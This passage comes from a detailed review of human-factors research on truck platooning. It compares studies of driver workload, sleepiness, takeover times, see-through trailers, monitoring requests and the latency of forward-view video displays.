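Workload in the red-car experiment was low, at 28 per cent overall. Participants rated the mental demand of detecting red cars at 39 per cent, compared with 26 per cent in the free-choice run, when they could do as they pleased. They also found detection more effortful and frustrating than free choice. Distress was lowest in the free-choice run. Worry was highest when they could only watch, and Heikoop suggests this may be because people with nothing to do start thinking about personal matters. In all three runs,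 participants were less engaged than before they started.

These results do not show that free choice is safe. Half of the participants still spent at least part of that run detecting red cars, and some said afterwards that this helped them keep their attention on the road. Others ate a sandwich or used their phones, and some found it least stressful to stop supervising the platoon. The participants as a group reported only 40 per cent of the red cars, although many were not trying to report them.

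*Acclimatizing to automation* (Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a real road raises workload and stress. The nine car-company employees followed a Jaguar in a Tesla Model S on British motorways in March 2016. Autopilot steered and kept a time gap of about 1 s at an average speed of 86 km/h, so the lead car was about 24 m away. A professional safety driver sat in the passenger seat. In one of the two drives, the participant pressed a button at each bridge over the motorway.

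Overall workload averaged 19 per cent, falling from 21 per cent in the first drive to 16 per cent in the second. Participants detected 88 per cent of the bridges, but one participant detected only 47 per cent. The button presses are hard to score exactly. Under the thesis's method, a press anywhere within 1,250 m could count as a hit, and the route had about one bridge per kilometre.

Unlike the people in the simulator, these drivers had something to supervise, and they took over from Autopilot 13 times in 18 drives. In some cases, according to the thesis, the car had failed to anticipate traffic merging in front of it or had followed the wrong lane line at an exit.

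The low workload on the road may have been due more to the drivers than to the automation. Heikoop and colleagues list other studies of Tesla's Autopilot in which workload ranged from 10 per cent, for drivers used to the car on a fairly empty motorway, to 43 per cent, for drivers new to it on a busy city ring road. Their own nine drivers were new to the Tesla but had far more training than most people, and they followed a car rather than a trailer.

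### Steering 10 m behind a trailer

The Swedish drivers were all men who mostly drove regional or long-haul routes. Nine came from a haulage company owned by the truck maker Scania and 15 from VTI's database of volunteers. Each completed three drives at about 82 km/h in a simulator with a moving platform.

In the baseline drive, the driver steered while ordinary cruise control held the speed, with no truck close in front. Under partial automation, the driver still steered, but his truck automatically stayed 10 m behind another. Under full automation, the truck also steered itself, and the driver did not have to do anything for 45 minutes, which made him more of a passenger than a supervisor.

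Drivers gave partial automation the highest workload scores, even though it relieved them of keeping their distance. Hjälmdahl and colleagues used several questionnaires, including one designed for driving (the Driver Activity Load Index), a simplified version of a general workload scale and a rating of time pressure.

| Questionnaire | Partial automation against cruise control | Partial against full automation | Full automation against cruise control |
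|---|---|---|---|
| Driver Activity Load Index | Higher, p = 0.06 | Higher, p < 0.01 | No clear difference, p = 0.12 |
| General workload | Higher, p = 0.08 | No clear difference, p = 0.14 | No difference, p = 0.96 |
| Time pressure | Higher, p = 0.049 | Higher, not significant | No difference, p = 0.85 |

Hjälmdahl and colleagues conclude that partial automation is more work for drivers than either full automation or cruise control. Results from the driving questionnaire support this well for full automation but are only suggestive for cruise control. An objective test, in which drivers reacted to signals at the edge of their vision, showed no effect of automation.

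The steering data are clearer. Under partial automation, drivers reversed the direction of the steering wheel about eight more times a minute than with cruise control. They also wandered more within the lane and drove about 10 cm further to the right. Hjälmdahl and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Damveld and Happee, who found that people steer more, and less accurately, when they can see no more than 15 m of road ahead. A driver 10 m behind a trailer sees no more than that, so he cannot see a bend coming and has to correct his course as he goes.

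More of the extra work therefore seems to have come from steering without a view of the road than from supervising the automation. If so, a longer gap should help. The 33 m gap of ENSEMBLE's support function is more than twice the distance at which Damveld and Happee found problems. Hjälmdahl and colleagues also mention truck drivers in the German project KONVOI, who reported no important difference in workload between automated and ordinary convoys.

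### Trust and acceptance

The Swedish drivers trusted cruise control more than either form of platooning and rated it as more useful and more satisfying. Partial and full automation did not differ on any of these measures, so relieving drivers of the steering did not improve their opinion of platooning. Some of the gap between cruise control and platooning may reflect the fact that the drivers were used to cruise control but were trying platooning for the first time, with only a minimal status display.

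Hjälmdahl and colleagues report that drivers rated their situation awareness higher in both automated drives than with cruise control, and suggest that drivers may believe they are more aware than they are. This is worrying because an overconfident supervisor may see no need to look up.

The ratings may mean the opposite, because they come from a family of scales adapted from an aviation scale on which 1 means an aircraft handles very well and 10 means the pilot cannot control it. The automated drives also received higher numbers on the trust scale from the same family, and Hjälmdahl and colleagues interpret those as lower trust, in line with their other trust questionnaire. If high numbers are bad on both scales, the drivers were reporting that they knew less about what was going on when they were 10 m behind a trailer. That result would be less surprising, and it would remove the evidence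 of overconfidence.

### Sleepiness and a falling heart rate

The fully automated drive was the easiest for drivers and made them the sleepiest. They rated their sleepiness on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (very alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). Full automation raised the rating by an average of 1.4 points over cruise control, and ratings for partial automation fell between the two.

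Each Swedish drive went from light traffic to heavy traffic and then to heavy traffic in fog. By the foggy stage, drivers were significantly sleepier than at the start in both automated drives, but not with cruise control. The sleepiness was more likely due to elapsed time than to fog, because the foggy stage always came last in the 45-minute drive. Steering slowed the onset of sleepiness under partial automation but did not prevent it.

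Hjälmdahl and colleagues note that drivers were 10 m behind another truck in both automated drives but not in the baseline drive. They suggest that the view of the trailer alone may have made the drivers more tired, because it gave them less to look at. Their experiment cannot separate this effect from that of automation, because it did not include a drive behind a trailer without automation or an automated drive with an open view.

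Heikoop did not ask about sleepiness in the same way, but he recorded heart rate, which fell over time in all three of his experiments.

| Experiment | First drive | Last drive | Difference between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cars | 72.5 beats per minute | 67.8 | At most 1.5, not significant |
| Letters | 78.2 | 72.8 | At most 1.8, not significant |
| Bridges, on the road | 71.1 | 66.4 | Not tested |

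How long people had been in the platoon mattered far more than what they were doing. Heikoop links the fall to lower stress and growing fatigue, but acknowledges that it may only reflect sitting still for a long time. Participants were also getting used to the laboratory, and earlier researchers had found the same decline in manual driving, which none of Heikoop's experiments included for comparison. In the red-car experiment, participants had their eyes closed for 5.1 per cent of the first half of a run and 6.9 per cent of the second. This fits growing drowsiness, but the eye tracker failed to track their eyes about half the time.

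The Swedish sleepiness ratings are better evidence, because each driver also drove for 45 minutes with cruise control. They also rule out a simple trade-off between overload and underload, since the truck drivers worked harder at the wheel with partial automation than with cruise control and still became sleepier. Steering takes constant small corrections, but it is monotonous when the driver can see only a trailer. Full automation removed the effort of steering, but the drive was still monotonous. Later road trials help check whether drivers become as sleepy in real traffic.

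### Whether a second task keeps the supervisor alert

If monotony is the problem, one remedy is to give the supervisor a task. The participants who looked for red cars without being asked had already given themselves one. But a task could also distract the supervisor from the road or replace boredom with stress.

Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of mental demands on situation awareness during platooning*, tested a task that occupies the mind but leaves the eyes free. A recorded voice read out a consonant every 15 seconds, and participants had to repeat the one they had heard two letters earlier. In one run they had no letters to remember, in another they were encouraged to do the task, and in a third they were required to do it. In alternating two-minute periods they also said aloud whatever they were thinking, so that the researchers could learn what they had noticed.

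The compulsory task raised mental demand to 71 per cent, and the optional one raised it to 55 per cent. Distress was significantly higher with the compulsory task than with no task. Participants got 64 per cent of the letters right when they had to answer and 41 per cent when answering was optional. Their accuracy declined during the run, so even the demanding compulsory task did not keep them alert.

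The letter task also changed what participants talked about. They spoke mostly about cars, lanes and overtaking in the run without letters, but mostly about remembering letters in the compulsory run. Of the passages that mentioned overtaking, 48 per cent came from the run without letters, 30 per cent from the optional run and 21 per cent from the compulsory one. The eye-tracking data were poor, but participants seem to have kept looking at the road in all three runs. Heikoop and colleagues suspect that they did not take in what they saw.

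That conclusion needs some care, because people who are reciting letters have less opportunity to talk about traffic. The software that analysed the transcripts counted 2,755 relevant terms in the run without letters, 2,194 in the optional run and 1,640 in the compulsory one, or 42, 33 and 25 per cent of the total. Remarks about overtaking were divided among the three runs in similar proportions, so most of their decline could have come from participants saying less about everything. Heikoop and colleagues acknowledge that the letters probably interfered with speaking. Testing whether participants knew where the surrounding cars were would have given more convincing evidence.

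They conclude that having no additional task is best for situation awareness, but also that designers should ask for some mental effort, at about the level of the optional task, to keep the driver more aware. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, and the experiment gives more support to the first.

A visual detection task, such as spotting red cars, has worked better. It kept people looking around, and they worried less than when they only watched. On the motorway, reporting bridges barely raised workload, which was 19 per cent with the task and 18 per cent without. In the simulator, people found detection more effortful and frustrating than choosing their own activity, and it did not stop their heart rate from falling. The task seems to reduce worry but add some effort for a driver who would otherwise sit and watch, which may be worthwhile, but it brings back the strain of paying attention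 for one who would otherwise read or eat.

Neither programme measured the benefit that would justify this drawback, because neither staged a failure after 40 minutes to see whether participants who had been looking for red cars reacted better than those who had only watched. Scanning the oncoming lanes might even delay a driver's reaction to brake lights in front. A task that made drivers judge real hazards would be more useful than spotting colours, but in Greenlee's results that kind of watching distressed participants and made their performance decline over time.

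Despite the high detection rates, Heikoop calls the supervising role of a platoon driver "currently misplaced", because participants missed some easy targets, their heart rates fell and they became less engaged. He adds that participants in the letter experiment developed increasingly elaborate ideas of how the automation worked. When he asked them to draw it, the average diagram grew from 8 elements before the first run to 11 after the last, and nobody completely revised a diagram. If automation never fails, its supervisors have no chance to discover that they have misunderstood it.

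He recommends relieving the driver of all responsibility and, until that is possible, using displays that keep the driver involved, such as a quiz. He also suspects that people were more likely to disengage because the vehicle in front blocked their view, and proposes a screen on its rear that shows the road ahead. The screen would also give a truck driver more useful things to watch for. Behind an ordinary trailer, a detection task can direct attention to oncoming cars or bridges, but not to hazards hidden by the trailer.

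## Dutch tests of taking back control, with and without a see-through trailer

A team at TNO, a Dutch institute for applied research, had professional truck drivers try the kind of screen that Heikoop proposed. The test is a chapter of the thesis by Zhang, who worked with the team and also studied how long people need to resume control of an automated vehicle. That time limits how much any screen can help, because a driver who sees trouble coming may still have to put something down, reach for the wheel and decide what to do.

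### What lengthens and shortens a takeover

Zhang and four colleagues pooled 129 experiments in which 4,556 people took back control. They measured takeover time from the takeover request (the system's signal that the driver must resume control), or from the appearance of a hazard if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 s, almost the same as the 2.76 s in the 93-study analysis that ENSEMBLE cited. Nearly all the experiments took place in simulators. Only five used a real car, and only three dealt with trucks.

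Many of the experiments compared two conditions directly. This table gives the average difference for each comparison.

| Change | Effect on takeover time | Five or fewer studies |
|---|---|---|
| More time available before a collision or other limit | +1.35 s | |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s | |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with being alert and having no task | +1.19 s | Yes |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s | Yes |
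| Visual task without a device in the hands | +0.29 s | |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s | Yes |
| Any takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s | |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s | |
| Request by sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal only | −1.41 s | Yes |

People took longer to take over when they had more time available. They often used the extra time to check their mirrors or adjust their seat before acting, so a long takeover time can reflect caution rather than inability. In 92 of the 129 experiments, each person went through several conditions, so many takeovers were not a first attempt. Because practice shortens takeover times, a driver who meets a rare failure on an ordinary working day would probably be slower than the averages.

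Conditions also differ between experiments in several ways at once. To separate their effects, Zhang fitted a regression model to the logarithm of the takeover time in seconds:

ln(takeover time) = 1.06 + 0.285 (Level 3 or higher) − 0.213 (audible request) − 0.180 (vibrating request) + 0.098 (visual task) + 0.231 (device in the hands) − 0.466 (high urgency) or − 0.219 (medium urgency) + 0.182 (other road users to consider)

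The model adds a logarithmic term for each condition that applies, so each condition multiplies the takeover time. For example, holding a device makes a takeover 1.26 times as long (e to the power 0.231). For a typical experiment with Level 3 automation, an audible request, a visual task and high urgency, the terms add up to 0.76 and the predicted time is 2.15 s. Holding a device raises this to 2.71 s. Low urgency instead of high raises it to 3.43 s.

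The model predicts that a driver who is supervising at Level 2 with no other task, and who hears an urgent warning, needs about 1.5 s to take back control. That is about 2.5 times a 0.6 s time gap, although the "high urgency" category includes situations with up to 8 s to spare. People can be quicker when they expect an emergency. In Japanese simulator tests that Zhang cites, participants who had been told to brake when the brake lights of the truck ahead came on did so in about 0.6 s. At the time gap tested, 0.45 s, they avoided a collision only if their truck braked harder than the one in front.

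The averages also don't show how long the slowest drivers took, and those drivers matter most for safety. Where the average takeover time was long, times usually varied widely between drivers (r = 0.82), and the averages exclude anyone who never responded. A quick response is not necessarily a good one, since people under time pressure tend to brake and steer more harshly.

### Planned takeovers in a truck simulator

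When a truck leaves a platoon at a motorway exit, there is no emergency and the automation can wait for the driver to take back control. To find out how long drivers might take, the TNO team put 22 professional truck drivers, aged 27 to 64, in a moving simulator with a DAF cab. Each driver's truck followed another at 80 km/h with a time gap of 0.8 s (17.8 m). The driver's truck controlled its own speed and steering, and the driver did not have to supervise it.

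In separate runs, the drivers watched the road for four minutes, used a handheld tablet for eight minutes or kept their eyes closed for eight minutes. A message and a sound then prompted them to take over, and they pressed a button on the steering wheel when they felt ready. The team used video recordings to measure how long each driver took to start moving their hands towards the wheel, and how long they then took to press the button.

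| Before the request | Average takeover time | Range | Until the hands moved | From then to the button press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | 2.45 s | 1.75–3.80 s | 0.78 s | 1.67 s |
| Using a handheld tablet | 5.53 s | 3.62–8.54 s | 0.91 s | 4.61 s |
| Eyes closed | 5.42 s | 2.19–11.31 s | 1.89 s | 3.53 s |

Drivers took over about 3 s sooner if they had been watching the road (p < 0.001). Using a tablet and closing the eyes caused similar delays for different reasons. Tablet users started to move almost as promptly as drivers who were watching the road, but then needed 4.6 s to reach the button. Drivers with closed eyes were slower to start moving, and one who seemed to have fallen asleep was confused for the first few seconds. Zhang, Wilschut and colleagues (2017) noted in an early summary of the experiment, *Driver Response Times when Resuming Manual Control from Highly Automated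 Driving*, that movement was the largest part of the takeover.

The videos explain much of the variation. Drivers who reached straight for the button took 2.0 s once their hands had started to move. Those who had to put the tablet away took 4.5 s, and the two who also put on or took off their glasses averaged 5.4 s. In six of the runs with closed eyes, the driver had leaned back to rest and had to readjust the seat, which brought the average to 5.7 s. Video was missing for 13 of the 66 runs. The team filled these gaps with statistical estimates before testing for significance, but differences of 3 s are unlikely to depend on these estimates.

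The team repeated the experiment with another group of professional drivers and analysed data from 22 of them. The tablet was now fixed to the centre console, and drivers looked for an arrow pointing up among arrows pointing left and right. They took back control about 2.8 s sooner than the drivers who had held the tablet, almost entirely because they moved faster. The two experiments also differed in other ways, including the task and the length of the automated drive, but the result agrees with the pooled analysis, which found that holding a device causes a long delay.

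The slowest takeover in the repeat experiment took 13.3 s. In both experiments, every takeover longer than 8.6 s was by a driver who had closed their eyes and seemed to have dozed off. If the platoon had kept control for 10 s after asking the driver to take over, every driver who was awake would have had enough time, but not all of those who seemed to be asleep.

Once drivers pressed the button, they were steering and braking by hand less than 20 m behind another truck. In the first experiment, the first 10 s were when they wandered most within the lane, and they widened the gap for about a minute and a half until it settled at around 2.7 s. Drivers who had been watching the road stayed closer to the truck ahead than those who had not. Zhang suggests that several minutes of looking at a nearby vehicle make a short gap seem normal.

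In some runs, the lead truck braked at 5 m/s² for 2 s soon after the driver had taken over. No one collided with it in the first experiment. Drivers who had been watching the road braked after 1.02 s and those who had been using the tablet after 1.16 s, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.27). The repeat also tested drivers who had closed their eyes, and one of the 22 braked too late and hit the lead truck.

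These results show that most drivers could cope with a moderate disturbance at a moment they had largely chosen. The lead truck slowed by about 36 km/h but did not stop, and in these runs the automation kept control until the driver felt ready.

### How truck drivers compare with car drivers

Most research on takeovers uses cars, so the TNO team compared the drivers in its first truck experiment with 18 car drivers. The car drivers used the same simulator, fitted with a BMW body, and followed at the same 0.8 s time gap, but at 100 km/h. They took over in 2.66 s after watching the road, 4.43 s after using a handheld tablet and 4.26 s after closing their eyes.

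Total takeover times did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.12), but truck drivers took longer to complete the movement (p = 0.023). The truck drivers were about eight years older on average, and several needed to change their glasses, while no car driver did. Zhang also suggests that drivers had to reach further to put the tablet away in the larger cab. Car experiments may therefore underestimate how long a truck driver needs to get ready, even if they reasonably predict how soon the driver understands the request.

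When the vehicle ahead braked after the takeover, truck drivers responded faster than car drivers. Those who had been using a tablet braked after 1.03 s, compared with 1.86 s for car drivers. Zhang attributes this to training and to truck drivers' awareness that their vehicles are hard to stop. She also describes their braking as less aggressive, because their peak deceleration averaged about 6.1 m/s², compared with about 7 m/s² for car drivers. That difference may be due to the vehicles, since no truck driver exceeded 6.22 m/s² and the averages were so close to this figure that it was probably the simulated truck's maximum.

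### Watching the road behind a see-through trailer

The 22 truck drivers in the first experiment faced an emergency at the end, which the team used to test a see-through trailer. Zhang, Wilschut and colleagues (2018) call the study exploratory in *The effect of see-through truck on driver monitoring patterns and responses*. They took the idea for the trailer from the Samsung Safety Truck, which shows live video of the road ahead on a large rear screen.

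Twelve drivers followed a truck with a simulated screen of this kind, and the other ten followed one with an ordinary trailer. The gap was only 0.3 s, or 6.7 m. The following truck drove itself. The team had told the drivers to pay attention to the traffic and gave them no other task.

After about five minutes, a message and a sound warned the drivers that they had to take over. The lead truck then swerved out of the lane, to the left for half of each group and onto the hard shoulder for the other half. This exposed a stationary vehicle 200 m from where the warning had started, and the driver had to brake or steer round it.

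An eye tracker recorded how long drivers looked at the windscreen, the left mirror, the dashboard and a small screen that showed the system's status. The team had usable recordings from ten drivers in each group. For comparison, it used recordings of 17 of the 22 drivers from an earlier run in which they drove manually behind a truck.

| Where drivers looked | Ordinary trailer | See-through trailer | Manual driving |
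|---|---|---|---|
| Windscreen | 61.7% | 73.0% | 84.7% |
| Left mirror | 3.9% | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| Dashboard | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Status screen | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Elsewhere | 32.9% | 22.7% | 12.5% |
| Average glance at the windscreen | 3.7 s | 8.3 s | 5.5 s |
| Glances at the windscreen per minute | 10.4 | 8.4 | 9.7 |

According to the abstract, drivers spent 10 per cent more time monitoring the road with the see-through trailer. They monitored it for 73.0 per cent of the time with that trailer and 61.7 per cent with the ordinary one, a difference of 11.3 percentage points, or 18 per cent more time. The team did not test whether this difference could be due to chance. Glances at the windscreen were significantly longer with the see-through trailer (p = 0.043), but the number of glances per minute did not differ significantly.

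A few drivers may account for much of the difference in glance length. Drivers behind the see-through trailer averaged 8.4 glances a minute and 8.3 s per glance. If every driver had matched both averages, each would have looked ahead for 70 s of every minute, which is impossible, so the drivers with very long glances must have made few of them. The statistical test also treated the manual drives as coming from a separate group of people, although the same drivers did both the manual and automated runs.

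The eye-tracking analysis treated the windscreen as a single area, so a driver staring at the back of an ordinary trailer counted as "monitoring the road". The percentages therefore do not show how much of the time drivers looked at the see-through screen. A plot of where their eyes rested offers some evidence that they did look at it, because they looked longer and more often towards the centre of the road, where the screen was.

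Drivers behind the ordinary trailer spent about a third of the time looking elsewhere, mostly out of the left window, as the videos show. Zhang interprets this as a decline in vigilance, but it could also be a reasonable response to having a trailer less than 7 m in front, since there was more to see at the side. Either way, the see-through trailer seems to have drawn drivers' gaze forward, at least for five minutes.

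### Whether milder braking was safer

No driver hit the stationary vehicle. Behind the ordinary trailer, seven drivers braked in their own lane, two changed lanes without slowing down, and one changed lanes and braked. Behind the see-through trailer, the numbers were eight, two and two. The next table compares the groups, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Measure | Ordinary trailer | See-through trailer | Published test |
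|---|---|---|---|
| Response time after the warning | 2.70 s (0.55) | 2.89 s (0.64) | t(20) = −0.73, p = 0.475 |
| Shortest time to collision | 4.42 s (0.79) | 4.13 s (0.66) | t(13) = 1.06, p = 0.309 |
| Hardest braking | 6.14 m/s² (0.27) | 5.28 m/s² (0.96) | t(14) = 2.28, p = 0.039 |
| Largest steering-wheel angle | 14.7° (3.6) | 12.6° (8.0) | t(13) = 2.44, p = 0.030 |

Time to collision is the time until the truck would hit the stationary vehicle if it kept its current speed. Its smallest value during the manoeuvre shows how close the driver came to a collision.

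Zhang and colleagues write that drivers "responded less severely" with the see-through trailer, meaning that they braked more gently and turned the wheel less. On average, these drivers also responded 0.2 s later and came slightly closer to a collision, though both differences could easily be due to chance.

The steering result does not match the published averages and standard deviations, which give a t of about 0.6, far from significant. Either the averages or the test result must contain an error. The braking result is roughly consistent with its averages, but its p-value of 0.039 would not be significant after a standard correction for the four comparisons made.

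The braking comparison is also based on only eight drivers in each group. It leaves out those who changed lanes, apart from one who then braked hard. The average for the ordinary trailer was 6.14 m/s², close to the simulated truck's apparent limit of 6.22 m/s². This suggests that almost everyone behind the ordinary trailer braked as hard as the truck allowed, while some behind the see-through trailer did not.

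Neither group needed to brake that hard. After a response time of 2.7 s, a driver at 80 km/h had about 140 m left and could have stopped with steady braking of 1.8 m/s². Zhang gives the time to the stationary vehicle as about 6.5 s, but 200 m at 80 km/h takes 9 s. The 9 s figure also fits the results better, because a response after 2.7 s would leave only 3.8 s of the 6.5 s, which is less than the average shortest time to collision in either group.

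Milder braking would be safer for a car close behind the truck, because the car's driver would have more time to react. This is a benefit in a platoon, since both safety-critical cases in ENSEMBLE's assessment involved a truck braking in front of a close follower. For the truck itself, the shortest time to collision is a better measure of safety, and it did not improve.

Zhang suggests that drivers with the see-through trailer may have spotted the stationary vehicle before the warning, which gave them time to prepare a calmer response. The experiment does not confirm this, because the published analysis does not show whether they looked at the vehicle on the screen. If they had seen it early, they might also have been expected to act early, but they did not. Zhang suggests that a faster response may have been unnecessary because there was enough time to avoid a collision.

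The emergency was unlikely to show a benefit from the screen, because drivers in both groups could see the stationary vehicle directly once the lead truck swerved away. The screen might have made more difference if the lead truck had braked hard in its lane, because only the drivers with the screen could have seen the hazard in advance.

### What one emergency per driver can establish

Each driver faced this emergency only once, so nobody could improve by repeating it, but the team also could not compare the same person with and without the screen. If one group happened to include more cautious drivers, their habits would look like an effect of the see-through trailer.

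With groups of 10 and 12 drivers, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect on response time. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.35 s faster with the see-through trailer to 0.73 s slower. The experiment therefore can neither establish nor rule out a gain of a third of a second, which would be valuable at a short gap.

The absence of collisions is also weak evidence of safety. Even if one driver in five would crash, a group of 12 would have no collisions about 7 per cent of the time. The drivers were also better prepared than on an ordinary trip, because they had been told to pay attention, had no tablet to put away and had already taken back control in earlier runs.

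The experiment therefore provides some evidence that drivers look ahead more when they have something to see, but very little that the screen makes them safer in an emergency. Zhang adds that a screen on the back of a trailer would be expensive and easily damaged, and suggests testing video inside the cab.

### Asking drivers to watch before they may have to take over

A see-through trailer gives drivers a reason to look ahead throughout the journey. Zhang, Zhenji Lu and their colleagues tested another way to restore attention. Drivers could do something else until the system issued a "monitoring request", which asked them to watch the road. The automation keeps driving after this request, and the driver takes over only if a takeover request follows.

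The researchers analysed data from 38 car drivers in a simulator at the Technical University of Munich. The car drove itself while they played Angry Birds or Candy Crush on a handheld tablet. It approached a series of zebra crossings on city streets with a speed of 50 km/h. At some, two pedestrians stepped out from behind a bus stop or a truck.

In one session, drivers received a monitoring request 12 s before each crossing and, if pedestrians were present, a takeover request 5 s before it. In another session, they received only the takeover request. Half the drivers started with each system, so practice should have affected both about equally.

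| When pedestrians crossed | Monitoring and takeover requests | Takeover request only | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes already on the road at the takeover request | 61 of 68 cases | 15 of 67 cases | Not tested |
| Hands on the wheel, relative to the takeover request | 0.38 s before | 2.64 s after | < 0.001 |
| Start of braking after the takeover request | 1.86 s | 2.30 s | < 0.001 |
| Shortest time to collision | 2.83 s | 2.56 s | 0.003 |
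| Hardest braking | 8.4 m/s² | 8.7 m/s² | 0.152 |

The monitoring request worked mainly by getting people ready to take over. Many put down the tablet and placed their hands on the wheel, although they had been asked only to watch. With the request, people braked 0.44 s sooner than without it when they had to take over, and they braked unnecessarily at only one of 114 empty crossings. They rated their workload at 21 per cent with the request and 27 per cent without it. Of the 38 people, 31 preferred the system with monitoring requests.

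Some of the benefit must come from the extra 7 s of warning. A takeover request issued as early as the monitoring request might have produced similar braking times, but the experiment did not test this. However, an early takeover request would have forced drivers to take control at every crossing where pedestrians might appear, including the empty ones.

Repeated requests with no hazard could teach drivers to ignore them. All the drivers kept looking up, but those who had not yet needed to take over tended to prepare their hands and feet less. By the third request, three of the six drivers who had met no pedestrians prepared their hands, compared with all three who had taken over twice. These groups are too small to show how behaviour would change over months of driving, when almost every request might be unnecessary.

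In the final session, drivers received a monitoring request and pedestrians crossed, but no takeover request followed. Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians, although they had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. They said they had relied on the system to tell them when to take over. The others took 2.37 s on average to brake, compared with 1.82 s the second time they had received both requests, and they braked harder.

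Those three collisions also matter for the see-through trailer, because a driver can look at a hazard, be physically ready and still wait for the automation to handle it or request help. A better view does not remove that problem, so drivers would also need to know which hazards the system can miss and when they must act without a request.

In a platoon, a map could trigger monitoring requests before motorway junctions or long-term roadworks, where a driver is more likely to have to take over, but it could not predict a sudden technical failure or debris on the road. In Munich, drivers who looked up could see the crossing because there was no vehicle in front of them. Drivers in a following truck would see a trailer instead, so a monitoring request could get their hands to the wheel in time but would not show them what was happening ahead.

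## The Korean test of a forward-view display in the cab

As an alternative to a see-through trailer, Zhang proposed showing the video inside the cab. In *Development of a Stability Index for Evaluating Drivers' Psychological Stability*, a Korean team (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a driving simulator, asking 20 truck drivers to choose a comfortable gap with and without a forward-view display. The drivers chose slightly shorter gaps with the display, and the team concluded that the display put them more at ease. Whether it could also help them supervise depends partly on how quickly the video reaches the cab.

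### From the lead truck's camera to the cab screen

The video comes from a camera on the front of the lead truck. A computer in that truck compresses each frame, a radio transmits it, and a computer in the following truck decodes it and sends it to a screen. The glass-to-glass delay is the time between an event in front of the camera and its appearance on the screen.

Recent measurements of this delay come from remote driving, in which a person steers a vehicle from a control station, but the steps are much the same. In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) connected a parked research car to a control station over a commercial 5G mobile network and found an average delay of 193 ms. They measured or estimated the other steps separately and attributed the remaining time to the camera.

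| Step | Delay | Distance travelled at 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Camera captures the frame and passes it to the computer | about 120 ms | 2.7 m |
| Computer in the vehicle prepares the frame | 39 ms | 0.9 m |
| Mobile network carries it | 15 ms | 0.3 m |
| Receiving computer processes it | 10.5 ms | 0.2 m |
| Screen refreshes | 8 ms | 0.2 m |
| Total | 193 ms | 4.3 m |

The radio link adds little to the total delay, and a direct link between two trucks would add even less. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (Cauchi, Solida and colleagues, 2026) puts the link at 18 to 20 ms over 5G and at 2 to 3 ms over short-range radio from a car to roadside receivers. *Link quality does not matter if you're too late* (Moerman, 2021), by an engineer at the chipmaker NXP, gives the same 2 to 3 ms for short-range radio of the kind used between platooning trucks. Switching from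 5G to direct radio would save about 16 ms, or less than 0.4 m of travel at 80 km/h, while a faster camera could save several times as much.

Cauchi and colleagues also measured the delay in the rest of the chain in a laboratory. They lit an LED in front of the camera every two seconds and timed how long a light sensor on the screen took to respond. Most results were between 150 and 160 ms, so the total delay with either radio link was below 0.2 s.

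The delay also varies from moment to moment. Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025), in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, filmed a running clock beside its image on a control-station screen and compared the two times in 100 readings. The average difference was 202 ms, but individual readings ranged from 150 ms to more than 300 ms. They estimate that the method is accurate to about 50 ms.

### What a delay of 0.2 seconds costs

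At 80 km/h, a truck travels 4.4 m in 0.2 s, so with a 0.2 s delay the display shows a stationary queue 4.4 m further from the lead truck than it is. With a 0.3 s delay, the error is 6.7 m.

Such errors matter at every moment to a remote driver who steers by the picture, and Testouri and colleagues considered their system safe only below 20 km/h. A driver in a following truck has a windscreen and an automated system that holds the gap, so they need the picture mainly for early warning of trouble and can tolerate more delay.

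The benefit depends on how the delay compares with the lead driver's reaction time. Suppose that both drivers take 1 s to react, both trucks have equally good brakes, and the following truck's automation fails to respond when the lead truck brakes for a queue. Without a display, the following driver reacts to the lead truck's brake lights and brakes 1 s after the lead truck, so at a time gap of 0.6 s the following truck hits the trailer. With a display that runs 0.2 s late, the following driver could see the queue 0.2 s after the lead driver and brake 0.2 s after the lead truck, with 0.4 s to spare.

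This best case requires the following driver to be looking at the screen when the queue appears, and to recognise it on a small picture as fast as the lead driver does through the windscreen. The display helps less if the lead truck's emergency braking reacts before a person would, and not at all if the lead truck brakes because of a fault that the camera cannot show.

Even a delayed picture could also help with debris. With a lead truck 16.5 m long and a gap of 13.3 m, the camera is about 30 m ahead of the following truck, which takes 1.3 s to cover that distance. A driver watching the screen could see a tyre in the road before it disappeared under the lead truck, at least 1.1 s before the following truck reached it. Without the screen, the driver would not see the tyre until it emerged from under the trailer, 0.6 s before the following truck reached it.

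The platoon brakes automatically without waiting for the video. For trucks 0.5 s apart, Moerman gives 50 ms as an example of the longest delay that collision avoidance can tolerate, about a quarter of a typical video delay.

A frozen picture could be more dangerous than a delayed one, because it would keep showing a clear road after a queue had formed. Designers would need to make the screen go blank or show a warning when new frames stop arriving.

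### Trucks that already carried such a screen

The idea was tried on real trucks years before the Korean test. For the European Truck Platooning Challenge of 2016, the truck maker DAF, TNO, NXP and the engineering firm Ricardo built a two-truck platoon called EcoTwin, with a planned time gap of 0.5 s. According to NXP, which supplied the radio, a camera in the lead truck streamed the road ahead to the driver behind, and the two drivers could talk over the same link. Moerman's slides on a version called EcoTwin II list the video as part of the safety system, along with the voice link, backup radio and a radar that detects cars cutting in.

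Peloton Technology, an American company, offered a similar screen in its PlatoonPro system, which began hauling customers' freight in 2018. The following truck controlled its own engine and brakes, but its driver steered. According to Peloton, a 7-inch display in the following truck showed the system's status and the view from the lead truck's camera. In Peloton's *It Takes Two to Platoon*, one driver describes checking the live video when the lead driver warned him over the radio of a possible hazard. Using the video to confirm a warning takes less sustained attention than watching it for the whole journey.

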